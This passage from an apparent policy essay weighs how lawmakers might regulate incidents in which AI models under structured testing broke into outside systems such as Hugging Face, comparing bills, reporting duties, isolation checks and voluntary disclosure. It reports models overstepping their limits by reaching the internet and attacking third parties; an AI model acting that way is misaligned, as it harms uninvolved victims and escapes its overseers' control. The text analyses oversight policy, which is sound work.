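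Reporting deadlines also help only once a company knows about an incident. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the main attack on July 11, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. A shorter deadline would not have sped up either discovery, but a duty to monitor tests as they run could have. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

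According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This would exclude all the break-ins, because they happened in structured tests. The bill's draft predates OpenAI's disclosure, so its sponsors may not have foreseen them.

The MONITOR Act would not have stopped a break-in by a research model that nobody intended to release. The SAFE AI Act fits the problem better, because evaluators inside a company could check how it isolates its tests, and liability would apply even if a model had no users. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. (The EU AI Act's reach over unreleased models is disputed.)

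### The case against regulating before release

Strict rules on internal work would take time and money. OpenAI said its new controls after the attack came "at the cost of research velocity", and a small company might find such controls harder to afford. Both state laws limit this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Weak controls also cause harm, but much of it fell on Hugging Face and the other victims, who had not agreed to the tests. Some precautions take little time or money. Anthropic thinks that telling its models which systems were out of bounds would probably have kept them off the internet.

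Secrecy is a harder problem because inspectors would see trade secrets and a detailed public report could teach attackers. Outside scrutiny still seems possible, since OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them publish their conclusions, though it could remove non-public information. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's research speed, saying it could help other developers go faster. A regulator bound by confidentiality could see such evidence without publishing it.

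The four companies' records give mixed support for relying on voluntary disclosure instead of new duties. OpenAI reported its incident promptly, and Anthropic searched for incidents of its own. But The Information reported Meta's break-in before Meta confirmed it, and Google's cases became public only on September 18, when The Wall Street Journal reported them, although Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July.

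The strongest reason for caution is that the rules could slow safety research. Researchers need to test models without safeguards, and they learn most when a model misbehaves. If a company had to report every bad result and could be fined for it, it might run fewer tests or look less carefully at the results. Requiring approval for each experiment would also delay work that could make the next model safer.

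Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a report whenever a model reaches an outside system and exempting misbehaviour that stays inside a sealed test. AISI's simulated exercises, for example, would stay exempt, although Anthropic warns that results from simulations may not carry over to the real world. Lawmakers could also require isolation checks only for tests that combine hacking tasks with disabled safeguards, which would not affect most safety research.
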